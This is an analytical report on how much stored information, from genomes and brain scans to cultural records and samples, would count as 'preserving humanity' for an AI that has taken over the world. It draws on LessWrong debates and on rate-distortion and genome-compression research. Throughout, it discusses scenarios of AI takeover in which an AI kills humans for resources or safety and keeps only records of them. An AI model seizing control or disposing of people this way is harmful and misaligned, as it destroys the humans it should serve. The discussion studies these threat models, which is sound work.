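# How much information must be kept to count as preserving humanity

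## The question and where it arose

The question of how much information must be kept to count as preserving humanity comes from arguments about what a powerful AI might do with people once it no longer needs them. In the scenario under discussion, an AI has taken control of the world. Its main goals have nothing to do with humans, but it cares slightly that humanity continues. It could leave billions of people living on Earth, or keep a few thousand of them somewhere remote. It could also keep no people and instead store information about them, such as their DNA, scans of their brains, and a copy of everything they wrote. An AI that cares only slightly has a reason to look for the option that uses the fewest resources while still counting as preserving humanity.

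A *weak preference* is a preference for humanity's continued existence on which an agent will spend only a tiny share of its resources. Agents with equally weak preferences can still want different things. Two agents might each spend at most a billionth of what they own, yet one might insist on living people while the other is content if people could in principle come back. A *record* is stored information about humans, such as a DNA sequence on a disk, that nothing is currently running, growing or living.

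### The 2023 exchange

The figures that make weak preferences worth arguing about come from a thread on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk and reasoning. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) argued that an AI wholly indifferent to humans would still kill them, both for resources and for its own safety. The biosphere contains energy and the sun contains far more, and an AI that enclosed the sun in collectors would freeze the Earth. Burning the biosphere as fuel might speed the AI up slightly, which matters because more galaxies become unreachable as the universe expands. Humans would also be a risk to it, since they had just built one superintelligence and could build another that might be a rival.

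Soares compared humans with horses after the arrival of the car. The horse population fell dramatically, and the remaining horses exist because some humans like having them. Soares anticipated the reply that an AI might also like humans a tiny bit, and answered it in only a few lines. He thought that getting an AI to care even that much, and to keep caring as it became more capable and reflected on its goals, was almost as hard as the whole alignment problem (the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend).

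Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought the real disagreement lay in those few lines, and he asked how many more resources an AI would get by killing humans. He guessed "something like 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion". Most of that gain comes from avoiding delay. Industrialising at full speed would wreck the human habitat, and keeping the Earth livable might slow an AI down by something nearer a month than a year, a very small loss compared with most of the reachable universe. The energy in the biosphere is negligible next to the delay. Christiano also reckoned that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious inconvenience from humans well under one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

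If that is roughly right, the resources gained by killing people are so small that almost any preference about people outweighs them. Christiano acknowledged that this applies to a faint wish to see humans gone as well as to faint concern for them, but he thought some faint concern quite likely. He argued that preferences form messily, and he knew of no plausible model of AI psychology that would make anyone confident that an AI had zero concern for the civilisation that built it. He also noted that people spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, about $100 a year, on preserving the environment or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Split among 8.3 billion people, $100 a year is about a millionth of a cent each (own calculation).

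Christiano offered these figures as rough guesses, but the conclusion does not depend on their precision. If the upper figure were a thousand times too low, sparing humans would still take only a millionth of all resources. The argument does assume that the AI is not at war. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths at around 50%, and his leading reason was war between AI systems, in which a few days' head start can decide who gets what. An AI that has already won can spare humans, but one still fighting might not be able to, even if it would take few resources.

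Soares's reply conceded more than his post had. He called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he would not count an optimised facsimile of humanity as the AI refraining from killing us. He observed that people who decide to preserve nature might well change it deeply, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals, and that an AI preserving humans in the same spirit could end up with something tuned to its own tastes. A later commenter argued more generally that caring about "something about humans" may go along with keeping humans alive and well in a system of modest ability, but not under very strong optimisation.

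Soares conceded that scenarios in which "the AI saves our brain-states and sells them to alien trading partners" were plausible, but he thought that people who ask why an AI would kill us have something else in mind, such as an AI that leaves them alone. He had described such a sale in earlier writing, which another participant quoted in the thread. In that scenario, an AI that wants only paperclips (the stock example of an indifferent optimiser) kills everyone, but scans their brains and saves the scans in case an alien civilisation later offers paperclips for them. Friendly aliens might buy the scans, and might give the people they revive a small territory to live in. Soares still saw this as humanity getting itself killed and then relying on "the competence and compassion of aliens".

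The paperclip maker in that story has no preference for humanity and keeps the scans as stock to sell. Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk, appealed to a similar motive in *Message to Any Future AI*, arguing that an AI might suspect it lives in a simulation whose owners are testing its benevolence, and behave accordingly. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* similarly argues that a superintelligence could have self-interested reasons to preserve its makers if it gives non-negligible probability to future observers, such as aliens or simulators. Such motives can lead an AI to keep humanity on a hard drive, as a weak preference can, but not necessarily with the same contents. A seller might sensibly keep more than an agent that only has to satisfy its own weak preference, because the seller has to guess what an unknown buyer will want.

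One commenter in the 2023 thread suggested that AIs trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally. Such an AI would leave existing humans alone because they are already there, would do the same for "octopus people", and would feel no urge to create humans if none existed. This motive is easy to confuse with a weak preference as defined above, but it concerns particular beings rather than whether humanity goes on.

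### A few yottabytes

The idea of a stored humanity appears in AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast published in 2025. In the darker of its two endings, an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030, and robots scan the victims' brains "for future study or revival". Five years later, a memory bank holds the genomes of all animals and plants, including humans, along with brain scans where appropriate. The AI also breeds human-like creatures that spend their days in office-like rooms approving of its work, and that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. So the scenario contains both the record and something close to Soares's facsimile, but it still treats humanity as lost, calling the contents of the memory bank the "sole surviving artifacts of an earlier era".

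A commenter suggested a size for such a record in a separate LessWrong discussion, where Turchin was arguing that a sufficiently large AI gives up almost nothing by sparing humans. The commenter objected that the share of its resources an AI gives up is the wrong measure, because a more advanced AI can do more with the same matter. They wrote that a matrioshka brain (a computer built as nested shells around a star) would not lose much, in risk or in benefit, by wiping out living humans while keeping "a few yotta bytes of data in cold storage". The data would encode people's genomes and connectomes (their DNA and the wiring of their brains) "for future recreation if needed". The commenter compared this with killing bacteria, saying that a person loses nothing by it as long as people could reinvent or rediscover anything the bacteria had to offer.

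Turchin answered that the bacteria were a poor comparison, because the AI would be keeping humans as insurance. He said a young AI should assign at least a 10% chance to living in a simulation, and he put its chance of meeting aliens at about 10%. In each case, he gave a 10% chance that having preserved humans would make a difference, so preserving them would remove a 2% risk to the AI's survival. He added that scanning brains takes a lot of resources for a very young AI, so it might have to keep people alive for a while anyway.

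The inputs to the 2% figure are plainly guesses. Even if they are right, they don't give the AI a reason to keep *living* humans, since a record would protect the AI just as well with any alien or simulator willing to accept one. Turchin seems to have seen this gap, as he proposed that humans who commit to running test simulations of unfriendly AIs should say in advance that an AI that merely freezes everybody does not count as friendly.

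### Data, genomes and brains

A *bit* is the smallest unit of information, a single choice between 0 and 1, and a *byte* is eight bits, enough for one letter of plain English text. Each larger unit is a thousand times the one before it. A terabyte is 10^12 bytes, a petabyte 10^15, an exabyte 10^18, a zettabyte 10^21 and a yottabyte 10^24. IEEE Spectrum's *Racing Toward Yottabyte Information* puts a small Sumerian clay tablet at a few hundred bytes, the three plays of Aeschylus's *Oresteia* at about 300,000, and a large private library in imperial Rome at 100 million or more. One yottabyte would hold about 400 million copies of the *Oresteia* for every person alive today (own calculation).

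A *genome* is a person's full DNA sequence. DNA is a long chain of paired chemical units called base pairs, and their order carries hereditary information. A person inherits one copy of the sequence from each parent, and each copy has about 3.1 billion base pairs. The genome guides the growth of the body, including the brain, but it does not contain what the person later learns.

*Neurons* are the brain's signalling cells, and a *synapse* is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. A *connectome* is a map of all the neurons in a brain and the synapses that join them. Nobody has made one for a whole human brain, but researchers have mapped a tiny piece of human brain tissue. *Groundbreaking 3D brain scan generated 1.4 petabytes of data from millimeter-sized sample*, an article by zohaibahd on the technology site TechSpot, reports that the tissue came from a woman having surgery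 for epilepsy. The researchers treated it to increase contrast, set it in resin and sliced it. Their reconstruction shows 57,000 cells and nearly 150 million synaptic connections.

A connectome, or wiring map, may leave out things that affect how a brain behaves, such as the strength of each synapse and the type of each neuron. A *brain state* is a static record of the connectome plus any other such details that determine the brain's behaviour. An *emulation* is a running computer model that reproduces a particular brain's inner workings as well as its outputs. Software that answered questions exactly as a dead woman would have, but through a quite different internal process, would not be an emulation of her.

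Last, a *cultural corpus* is a collection of texts, recordings, images, data and software that people have made. It can contain much about individuals (diaries, medical files, home videos), but only what somebody recorded.

### The amount, and whether it counts

The commenter who proposed a few yottabytes didn't explain how they calculated the figure. If "a few" means three, each of 8.3 billion people gets about 360 terabytes, or 0.36 petabytes (own calculation). The images of that one speck of brain took 1.4 petabytes, roughly four times as much. The figure could still be large enough, because raw images take up much more room than the map that researchers extract from them, and an AI might have better ways of scanning and compressing. But the amount needed depends heavily on what exactly the AI stores, and "genomes and connectomes" is too vague to determine that. The figure also assumes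 that the AI stores everybody. Storing only a thousand people, or only DNA, would take far less space.

The phrase "for future recreation if needed" also matters, because data alone cannot recreate anyone. Recreation requires a *decoder*, which is everything needed to turn a record back into what it describes, including knowledge, machines, cells and carers. The decoder has to read a genome and grow a child from it, or read a brain state and run it. An AI that throws the decoder away, or never builds one, has kept much less than one would expect from the number of bytes.

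Another question is whether any amount of information is enough, given that a stored person is not living. People in these discussions drew the line in different places, often without noticing that they differed. One participant in the 2023 thread at first gave even odds that a misaligned AI which takes over kills more than 99% of people, and later lowered the figure, but did not count it as killing if the AI froze everyone's brains and revived them afterwards. Soares counted the sale of brain scans to kind aliens as death. In a later discussion, someone remarked that when certain people say a misaligned AI might be "a bit nice", they usually picture brain states kept on a hard drive to be sold. Others who talk about AI sparing humanity picture existing people living long lives in a small utopia.

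The AI in the opening case need not share these human opinions about survival. What it keeps depends on what its own preference is for. Christiano's argument shows that a victorious AI with a weak preference would probably have enough resources to leave people alive. But a record might satisfy the same preference with fewer resources, and the argument does not show that the AI would still keep people alive in that case.

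There are four main candidates. The AI could keep genomes, the DNA sequences of some or all people. It could keep brain states, and perhaps with them what individuals remember and how they think. It could keep cultural corpora, the things people made, with no biological record of their makers. Or it could keep a representative sample, a small group of people, living or recorded, who represent the variety of the rest.

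## How a preference fixes the size of the record

These four records differ in size by many orders of magnitude. Which one is big enough depends on what the AI can lose while still getting what it wants, so measuring them more carefully would not answer that question. A list of everyone's name and date of birth leaves out almost everything about them, but it would be complete for an agent that only wanted a register of who had lived.

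The same problem comes up in Eubanks (2008), *Survival Strategies*, which calculates the odds that something can last forever. The analysis applies to a species, a civilisation or the files on a hard drive, but only once someone has defined survival. If each drive has an even chance of failing in any year, and the owner replaces the failures and adds one more independent copy every year, the files have about a 29% chance of lasting forever. But copying only helps if the survival of a copy counts as survival, and Eubanks notes that it doesn't for an original oil painting.

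### Five readings of the preference

Someone who says that an AI might care slightly whether humanity continues could mean at least five things.

On the *species reading*, the AI wants it to remain possible for humans to exist again. It could replace every living person with a stranger and still satisfy this preference, as long as the strangers were human. The reading leaves open how human they must be, so the optimised facsimile that Soares worried about in *But why would the AI kill us?* would satisfy a loose version but not a strict one.

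On the *individual reading*, the AI wants the particular people alive now to continue, and a stranger is no substitute, however similar. Many of these people could die even if the species survives. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if an AI takes over, about half of all living people die on average, but the chance of literal extinction is only around 25%. The first figure is higher because it includes deaths in outcomes where the species survives.

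On the *culture reading*, the AI wants someone to carry on human languages, music, laws, jokes and religions. Perhaps it doesn't matter who, and they might not need a human body. On the *knowledge reading*, the AI wants facts about humans to stay available, which doesn't require bringing anyone back. An AI that studies its own origins, or wants to predict what other evolved species are like, could have this preference without any fondness for people.

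Last, on the *wishes reading*, the AI wants humans to get what they themselves want. Accuracy doesn't matter here, because even a flawless record of a woman who wanted to go home to her children would not give her what she wanted. People disagree about whether any record could satisfy this reading.

An agent that holds several of these preferences needs a record that satisfies all of them. This record need be no larger than the separate records added together, and it will be smaller if they overlap.

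### Bits and permitted loss

The engineer Claude Shannon worked out in 1948 how to measure the size of a record. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* treats a message as "one selected from a set of possible messages", so its size depends on how many messages were possible. Picking out one of M equally likely messages takes log₂ M bits. Thirty-three bits are enough to pick out one person from 8.3 billion, because 2^33 is about 8.6 billion (own calculation).

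When some messages are likelier than others, a good code gives the shortest forms to the common ones, as telegraph operators gave the single dot to the letter E. *Entropy*, written H, is the average number of bits per message under the best possible code:

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible messages. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A yes/no trait that 11% of people have comes to about half a bit per person, because a reader who guessed "no" every time would usually be right.

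Entropy gives the size of an exact copy. But a person's height, or the strength of a synapse, varies continuously, and its exact value has infinitely many digits, so every finite record of a body loses something. Shannon thought that dwelling on this "evades the real issue", since in practice people want a copy that is good enough. Saying how good requires a *distortion measure*, a rule d(x, y) that puts a number on how bad it is to end up with y when the original was x. The *rate-distortion function* R(D) is the fewest bits that keep the average distortion at or below D:

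R(D) = the smallest I(X; Y) for which the average of d(X, Y) is at most D

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits of information that the reconstruction Y gives about the original X. The minimum is taken over every possible way of turning originals into reconstructions. Shannon proved that codes can get arbitrarily close to this minimum but cannot go below it. According to IEEE's *Rate-distortion*, Shannon formalised R(D) in a 1959 paper, and the theory underlies the JPEG, MPEG and MP3 formats.

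An MP3 file is small because the format's designers chose a measure that hardly counts the loss of sounds nobody can hear. Vereshchagin and Vitányi write in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* that choosing a distortion measure usually means selecting which aspects of the original are relevant. Shannon mentions another measure for speech, the share of words a listener gets wrong. A recording that replaced a mother's voice with a synthetic one could score perfectly on that measure, but her children would think they had lost what they wanted.

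Each reading of the preference likewise has its own distortion measure, and so its own R(D). The wishes reading fits least well, because it compares the outcome with what people want rather than with what they are.

### A thousand traits

In a simplified example, each of 8.3 billion people is described by their answers to 1,000 yes/no questions. Half of all people answer yes to each question, and no answer helps to predict any other. Real traits are not like this, but these assumptions make the arithmetic easy (all figures in this example are this report's own calculations).

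| What the AI insists on keeping | Size for everyone |
|---|---|
| Every answer, and whose it is | 1.04 terabytes |
| Every person's set of answers, but not whose it is | 1.00 terabytes |
| Every answer and whose it is, with 1% of answers wrong | 0.95 terabytes |
| Every answer and whose it is, with 11% of answers wrong | 0.52 terabytes |
| The exact number of people answering yes to each question | 4.1 kilobytes |
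| The share answering yes to each question, to within one percentage point | 750 bytes |

The exact record needs one bit per answer, 8.3 trillion in all. If a share D of the answers may be wrong, a record of evenly split yes/no answers needs R(D) = 1 − H(D) bits per answer, where H(D) is the entropy of a trait that a share D of people have. H(0.11) is almost exactly a half, so a record that may get 11% of the answers wrong needs about half as many bits.

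Allowing 11% errors saves 50% of the space. Deleting half the answers and guessing them later would save as much, but half of the guesses would be wrong, for an error rate of 25%. A better code works on the whole record at once. If there are N answers, there are 2^N possible records, and about 2^(N/2) of them differ from any given record in no more than 11% of places. So a list of roughly 2^(N/2) sample records should be able to include one within 11% of every possible record. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that a list only slightly longer than this is enough. The AI then stores the nearest sample's number on the list, which takes about N/2 bits.

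Each person reconstructed from that record has about 110 of their 1,000 answers wrong. They are still easy to identify, since even the most similar stranger in the world would differ from them on about 400 answers.

Leaving out who gave which answers saves surprisingly little space. *Compressing Multisets with Large Alphabets using Bits-Back Coding* (2021) gives log₂ n! bits as the most that ignoring the order of n items can save, where n! is the number of possible orders. For everyone alive, that is about 33 gigabytes, or 3% of the exact record. An AI that discards the names but wants to keep every existing combination of traits still has to store a terabyte.

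The record shrinks only when the AI discards the combinations of answers. If its preference is only about the share of people who answer yes to each question, it can store 1,000 numbers instead of 8.3 billion rows. Rounding each share to the nearest odd percentage (1, 3, 5 and so on up to 99) introduces an error of at most one point. That leaves 50 possible values, which fit into 6 bits. The full record is then 6,000 bits, about as much as 120 words of English, whether it describes all of humanity or a single village.

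*Benefiting from Disorder* (Varshney and Goyal, 2007) opens with a record of this kind. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv" to establish that a discovery was his. Two years later he published the sentence they spell, *ut tensio sic vis*, "as is the extension, so is the force". Readers in 1676 had the right number of each letter but not the order, so they did not have the law of springs.

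In the example, losing the combinations does no harm on the species reading because the answers are independent. Tossing 1,000 coins for each new person would produce a population with the same statistics as the old one. But real traits are correlated, and a population rebuilt from separate figures for age and hair colour would include many toddlers with grey hair. When Shannon imitated English, letters drawn at their usual frequencies gave "OCRO HLI RGWR", while words drawn according to which word tends to follow which gave "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Storing a figure for each of the 1,000 traits and for every pair of them would take about 375 kilobytes, still a tiny fraction of a terabyte. Links between traits also make an exact record smaller, because a reader can predict some answers from others. Genomes compress well for a similar reason, since all people share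 most of their genome.

### The decoder

The 750 bytes are for a reader who knows the questions but not how people answer them. A reader who knew that everyone's answers were like coin tosses would not need them, because in a population this large every share would be within a few thousandths of a percentage point of 50%. Varshney and Goyal prove a similar general result, that with enough unordered items the error can be made as small as one likes without storing any bits.

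The length of a description depends on what the reader already knows. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines K(x) as the length of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. A row of 10,000 ones has a very small K, since a one-line loop prints it. The results of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. The *conditional description length* K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. One person's 1,000 answers take 1,000 bits to describe to a stranger, but only 33 bits to describe to a reader who already has the full terabyte and needs only the row number (own calculation).

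Information supplied to the decoder still has to be stored, though. Vereshchagin and Vitányi credit Kolmogorov and Levin with the rule that, up to a small error, K(x, y) = K(y) + K(x|y). Describing x and y together takes about as many bits as describing y and then using it to describe x. Moving bits from the record to the decoder therefore doesn't change the total, and the AI saves space only if it was going to keep y anyway.

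Engineers are having much the same argument about language models. Any model that predicts text can also compress it, as *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) explains. A word takes one bit to store if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about ten bits if the model gave it one in a thousand. But the reader needs the same model to recover the text, and models are very large. *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) reports that researchers disagree about whether to count the model's parameters as part of the compressed file. *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws* (2025) describes NNCP, a program by Fabrice Bellard that trains its model on the data it is compressing. The decompressor can repeat the training as it goes, so nobody has to store the model.

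A short record can be enough for an AI that learned from human text and still uses what it learned, because the AI is itself a large part of the decoder. The same record would be of little use to a successor that had never learned a human language.

A reader who knows no human language needs a longer record, with dictionaries, grammars and labelled pictures ahead of the encyclopaedia. In theory the extra length is a fixed amount. Grünwald and Vitányi show that switching from one programming language to another changes K by no more than the size of a translator between them, however long x is. A primer in human languages would be a tiny fraction of a zettabyte of culture, but nearly all of a record whose other contents came to 750 bytes.

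That result assumes that both readers have a general-purpose computer, but rebuilding a person takes more than computing. A reader without human cells needs a longer record that includes instructions for making them, but no record can contain the machine that carries out those instructions or the adults who raise the child.

### What the mathematics cannot settle

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a K of at least a billion bits. This second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet no program shorter than a billion bits can print that string. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

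In practice, people run an ordinary compressor and take the size of the output as an estimate. *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* extends this to records with permitted errors, using a genetic algorithm (a search that breeds and selects candidate solutions) to look for good approximations. Such estimates can be too high but never too low. A superintelligence might well find a shorter record than any human engineer could, but it would not in general be able to tell whether it had found the shortest. Even a perfect compressor can't shorten most strings by much, because fewer than one in 2^k has a description more than k bits shorter than itself. In the thousand-trait example, it could save more than 20 bits on fewer than one in a million of the possible sets of answers.

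No calculation can settle the choice of distortion measure, because it is a judgement about what is worth keeping. Warren Weaver, who wrote an introduction to Shannon's theory, warned readers not to confuse information with meaning, since a meaningful message and a nonsensical one can contain the same amount of information. Later theorists have tried to get closer to meaning. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a method that splits an object's shortest description into a structural part, which gives the pattern, and a random part, which gives everything else. They locate the "meaningful" information in the structural part. For the thousand traits, the structural part is a single sentence saying that the answers are independent and evenly split, and the random part is the terabyte. An AI that wants the species to be able to exist again might be satisfied with keeping only the structural part. But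 everything that distinguishes one person from another is in the random part, so an AI that wants to preserve individuals would have to keep that too.

An AI that settles on one reading still has choices of this kind to make. The 11% in the example is an average over all answers, and it can be reached in different ways. The AI could get about 110 answers wrong for every person. Or it could keep 78% of people perfectly and guess the rest, which would also make 11% of all answers wrong but would in effect delete 1.8 billion people (own calculation). Both records score the same, so an AI on the individual reading would need some other measure to choose between them. It might reasonably prefer either one, depending on whether it minds more about everyone coming back slightly wrong or about some people not coming back at all.

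## Storing genomes

DNA is the easiest of the four records to measure because it is already a sequence of letters. Each base pair is one of four letters (A, C, G or T), so it takes two bits to store. One copy of the genome has 3.1 billion letters and takes 0.78 gigabytes. A person's two copies take 1.55 gigabytes, and the genomes of all 8.3 billion people take about 13 exabytes (own calculation).

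Even uncompressed, this is only about one part in 230,000 of the roughly three yottabytes that the LessWrong commenter suggested for genomes and connectomes together (own calculation). Genomes therefore add very little to the size of a record that also includes brains, and their size matters mainly to an AI that plans to keep only genomes.

### From one genome to everyone's

A single genome barely compresses. Yanovsky (2011), in *ReCoil*, reports that it is hard to get significantly below two bits per letter. DNA's many repeats are only approximate, and general-purpose programs such as gzip cannot exploit them. *Hecate* (2026), which introduces a newer compressor, still describes the limits on compressing a genome without a reference genome as "rigid and disappointing".

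Compression works much better when the decoder already has another human genome. *GDC 2* (Deorowicz, Danek and Niemiec, 2015) cites an estimate that two people's genomes are 99.5% identical. An AI can therefore store one *reference genome*, an agreed human sequence, and record every other genome as a list of differences from it. Christley and colleagues used this method to compress the genome of James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, to 4.1 megabytes. They saved further space by pointing to known variants in public databases instead of spelling them out. A later group reached 2.5 megabytes. At 4 megabytes each, everyone's genomes would take 33 petabytes (own calculation).

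Decoding Watson's file requires a reference genome and a map of known variants, which together are much larger than the file. *Handling the data management needs of high-throughput sequencing data* puts the reference at about 3 gigabytes and the map at about 1.2 gigabytes. An AI that kept only Watson's genome would use less space by storing it uncompressed, since the three files together are nearly three times the size of the uncompressed genome. But an AI that keeps the genomes of 8.3 billion people needs to store those 4.2 gigabytes only once.

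Lists of differences from one reference still contain a lot of repetition, because people inherit their variants in long runs from shared ancestors. The GDC 2 program removes much of it in two passes. The first pass describes each genome as stretches that match the reference, separated by occasional mismatched letters. The second pass compares these descriptions and, where one repeats a run of matches and mismatches from a genome already processed, replaces the run with a pointer to the earlier copy. The program fitted 1,092 people into about 700 megabytes, not counting the reference. That is 640 kilobytes each, or 5.3 petabytes for everyone alive at the same rate (own calculation).

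That rate is probably too low for an exact record. The genomes came from the 1000 Genomes Project, which aimed to find variants that at least 1% of people carry. Rarer variants are harder to compress because fewer people share them. Lists of variants also tend to leave out the parts of the genome that are hardest to sequence.

Deorowicz, Danek and Li (2023), in *AGC*, instead compressed complete assembled genomes, including the centromeres (the repetitive regions where a chromosome's two halves join). They reduced 94 human genome copies and two references from 293 gigabytes to 1.45 gigabytes. That is 15 megabytes per copy, or 30 per person, nearly 50 times the GDC 2 figure, and 250 petabytes for everyone (own calculation). The gap is partly due to the small collection, which has less shared sequence to exploit, and partly to AGC's design, which gives up some compression so that users can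 extract any one genome in under three seconds. But some of the gap reflects real biological detail. *HPRC2*, a 2026 release from the consortium that produced those assemblies, reports that each person's genome contains more than 100,000 variants that existing references do not describe succinctly.

### Half a million volunteers

An AI could discard most of a genetic dataset like that of UK Biobank, which holds DNA and health data on about half a million British volunteers. *A haplotype reference panel constructed from 490,319 UK Biobank genomes* started from files totalling 1,509 terabytes. That is 3.1 gigabytes per person, twice as much as writing out every letter would take (own calculation). The researchers cut the total to 4.1 terabytes by keeping little more than the variants and who carried them. Most of what they dropped concerned how well the sequencing supported each result. The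 sequencing machines' raw output is even larger. Deorowicz and Grabowski (2013), in *Data compression for sequencing data*, put it at 225 gigabytes for one genome read 30 times over, which would come to 1.9 zettabytes for everyone (own calculation).

The smallest files from real biobank data come from Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Highly efficient genotype compression leveraging genealogical relatedness*. Their program, kodama, infers how stretches of DNA descend from one another and stores each stretch as a sum of its ancestors. Suppose a stretch i has two parents, j and k, which both descend from l. Adding j and k would count the variants from l twice, so the program subtracts l once and then adds any new mutations m:

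xᵢ = xⱼ + xₖ − xₗ + mᵢ

Kodama reduced the genetic variant data of 199,911 people from 2,347 gigabytes to 26.5, plus 3.5 gigabytes of labels. The total is 150 kilobytes per person, or 1.2 petabytes for 8 billion people (own calculation).

The storage needed per person should fall as a collection grows, because each person added has closer relatives already in it. Shen and colleagues say this is why their method did much better on UK Biobank than on 3,202 people from the 1000 Genomes Project. But their figures for chromosome 21 work out to about 2.2 kilobytes per person for both 200,000 and 490,000 people (own calculation). These two datasets were prepared differently, which may hide some improvement. Half a million volunteers are also less than 1% of the British population, so most of their parents, children and cousins are missing. A record of everyone alive would include far more close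 relatives.

### Simulated family trees

Researchers have used simulations to estimate the size of such a record. They use a format called a *tree sequence*, which stores the ancestry of a set of genomes and places each mutation on it once. tskit's *What is a tree sequence?*, a guide to the software library for this format, gives an example with ten genomes of 1,000 letters each. Three family trees describe their ancestry, one for each part of the chromosome. The trees differ because of recombination, in which a parent's two copies of a chromosome swap sections before the parent passes one on, so neighbouring stretches can come from different ancestors. Twelve mutations on the branches account for every difference among the ten genomes. Neighbouring trees share most of their branches, and the file stores each shared branch once.

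In 2019 Jerome Kelleher and colleagues predicted, in *Inferring whole-genome histories in large population datasets*, that such a file would take about 1 tebibyte (1.1 terabytes) for 10 billion simulated chromosomes, compared with 25 pebibytes in the usual format. Each simulated chromosome had 100 million letters, about a thirty-first of one genome copy, and the world's 8.3 billion people have 16.6 billion genome copies. If file size grows in proportion to both the length and the number of sequences, everyone's whole genome would take about 57 terabytes (own calculation). Shen and colleagues' summary of the 2019 result, that the entire human population might fit in one terabyte, is therefore too low for whole genomes.

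In the simulations, the software had the true family tree. With real people, it has to infer the tree from DNA data that contains sequencing errors, and Shen and colleagues note that Kelleher's inference program often makes real datasets larger instead of smaller. The program might do better with denser data. Jeffery, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Population-scale Ancestral Recombination Graphs with tskit 1.0*, report a tree sequence of 2.48 million real coronavirus genomes that takes up 32 mebibytes, or about 14 bytes per genome of some 30,000 letters (own calculation). Viruses are an easier case because they recombine much less than people do, but this result shows that the format can work on real data.

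### What a child's genome adds

We can estimate the smallest possible record from how inheritance works. Suppose the AI has already stored the genomes of a girl's parents. Almost all her DNA is copied from theirs, so the AI only has to store which pieces she inherited and any new mutations.

Her mother has two copies of each chromosome, and the egg carried a mixture of the two. To describe the mixture, the AI notes which copy each chromosome starts with and the positions where it crosses over to the other. The sperm needs the same description. Egg and sperm together have some 70 crossovers. The girl also has about 70 new mutations that neither parent has. The sizes are as follows (own calculation):

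| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| Which two people are her parents (33 bits each) | 66 |
| Which copy each of 46 chromosomes starts with | 46 |
| 70 crossover positions (32 bits each) | 2,240 |
| 70 mutations (33 bits for the position, 2 for the new letter) | 2,450 |
| Total | 4,802 |

This is 600 bytes per person, or 5 terabytes for 8.3 billion people. A more efficient code could save about an eighth of it, because the order of the entries in each list doesn't matter. It could save a little more because crossovers are more common in certain places. But nobody can predict exactly where a particular child's crossovers and mutations will fall, so an exact record cannot be much smaller than this.

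The calculation simplifies inheritance by treating every mutation as a change to one letter and every crossover as a clean switch. In a 2025 study of a four-generation family that also covered the repetitive regions, David Porubsky and colleagues counted between 98 and 206 new mutations per child. At 206, the record would roughly double, to about 10 terabytes. Cells also mutate during life, so no single sequence is exactly right for a whole body, but the calculation ignores these changes.

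A more serious problem is that many people's parents are dead, so the AI would not have their genomes. If a billion people had no stored parents and the AI kept each of them as a 4-megabyte list of differences, those people alone would take 4 petabytes, 800 times the 5 terabytes (own calculation). The AI could instead work out the dead ancestors' genomes and store them too. Demographers at the Population Reference Bureau estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born. At 600 bytes each, they would take about 70 terabytes (own calculation). That is close to the 57 terabytes from the simulations, but the inputs are so rough that the agreement is partly luck.

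The AI could not recover those ancestors' DNA completely. According to tskit, a tree sequence can be used to deduce an ancestor's DNA from the mutations that descendants inherited, but only in regions that somebody in the sample inherited. The missing regions would matter only if the AI wanted to preserve the dead as well as the living.

The totals for the whole population cover a very wide range (all own calculations, at the rates given above):

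| What the AI keeps | Per person | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sequencing output | 225 gigabytes | 1.9 zettabytes |
| Every letter of both copies | 1.55 gigabytes | 13 exabytes |
| Complete assemblies, compressed with AGC | 30 megabytes | 250 petabytes |
| Differences from a reference, as for Watson | 4 megabytes | 33 petabytes |
| Differences shared between people, with GDC 2 | 640 kilobytes | 5.3 petabytes |
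| Inferred ancestry, with kodama | 150 kilobytes | 1.2 petabytes |
| Simulated ancestry | 6.8 kilobytes | 57 terabytes |
| Changes from stored parents | 600 bytes | 5 terabytes |

Some of the savings come from better compression and some from leaving out hard regions, so the rows are not exact substitutes. An AI that interprets "preserving humanity" as preserving the species wouldn't need most of this data, since the 460 genome copies in *HPRC2* capture over 99% of the common variation found in a large American study.

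### The crystal in the salt mine

The University of Southampton's *Human genome stored on 'everlasting' memory crystal* (2024) describes a small disc of glass resembling fused quartz, in which researchers led by Peter Kazansky wrote a full human genome with ultra-fast lasers. They sequenced each of the roughly three billion letters 150 times to ensure accuracy. The disc is in the Memory of Mankind archive, a time capsule in a salt cave in Hallstatt, Austria. The team hope it could provide a blueprint for restoring humanity after extinction, even billions of years from now, "should science allow".

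Kazansky's team also engraved a visual key above the data, because the disc might be found by a species or machine that shares no frame of reference with humans. The key shows hydrogen, oxygen, carbon and nitrogen, then the molecules that form the four bases of DNA, their place in the double helix, and how genes sit in a chromosome that can go into a cell. The team indicated which species the genome belongs to with a homage to the plaques on the Pioneer spacecraft.

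The key seems a sensible primer for a reader who knows no human language, but it stops at the cell. A finder who understood it perfectly would know that a chromosome goes into a cell but would still have to get a human cell from somewhere. The disc also holds only one genome, so the people grown from it would be more or less identical twins. Storage space is not the obstacle, since the largest crystals hold up to 360 terabytes, enough in principle for everyone's genome at the simulated rate.

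### What the decoder has to supply

In ordinary reproduction, the first part of the decoder is an egg cell. It contains the machinery that reads DNA and builds proteins, along with mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy and carry their own short DNA sequence. The AI could add that sequence to the record using very little extra storage. The rest of the egg is a working physical object that came from an earlier working cell, and so on back to the origin of life.

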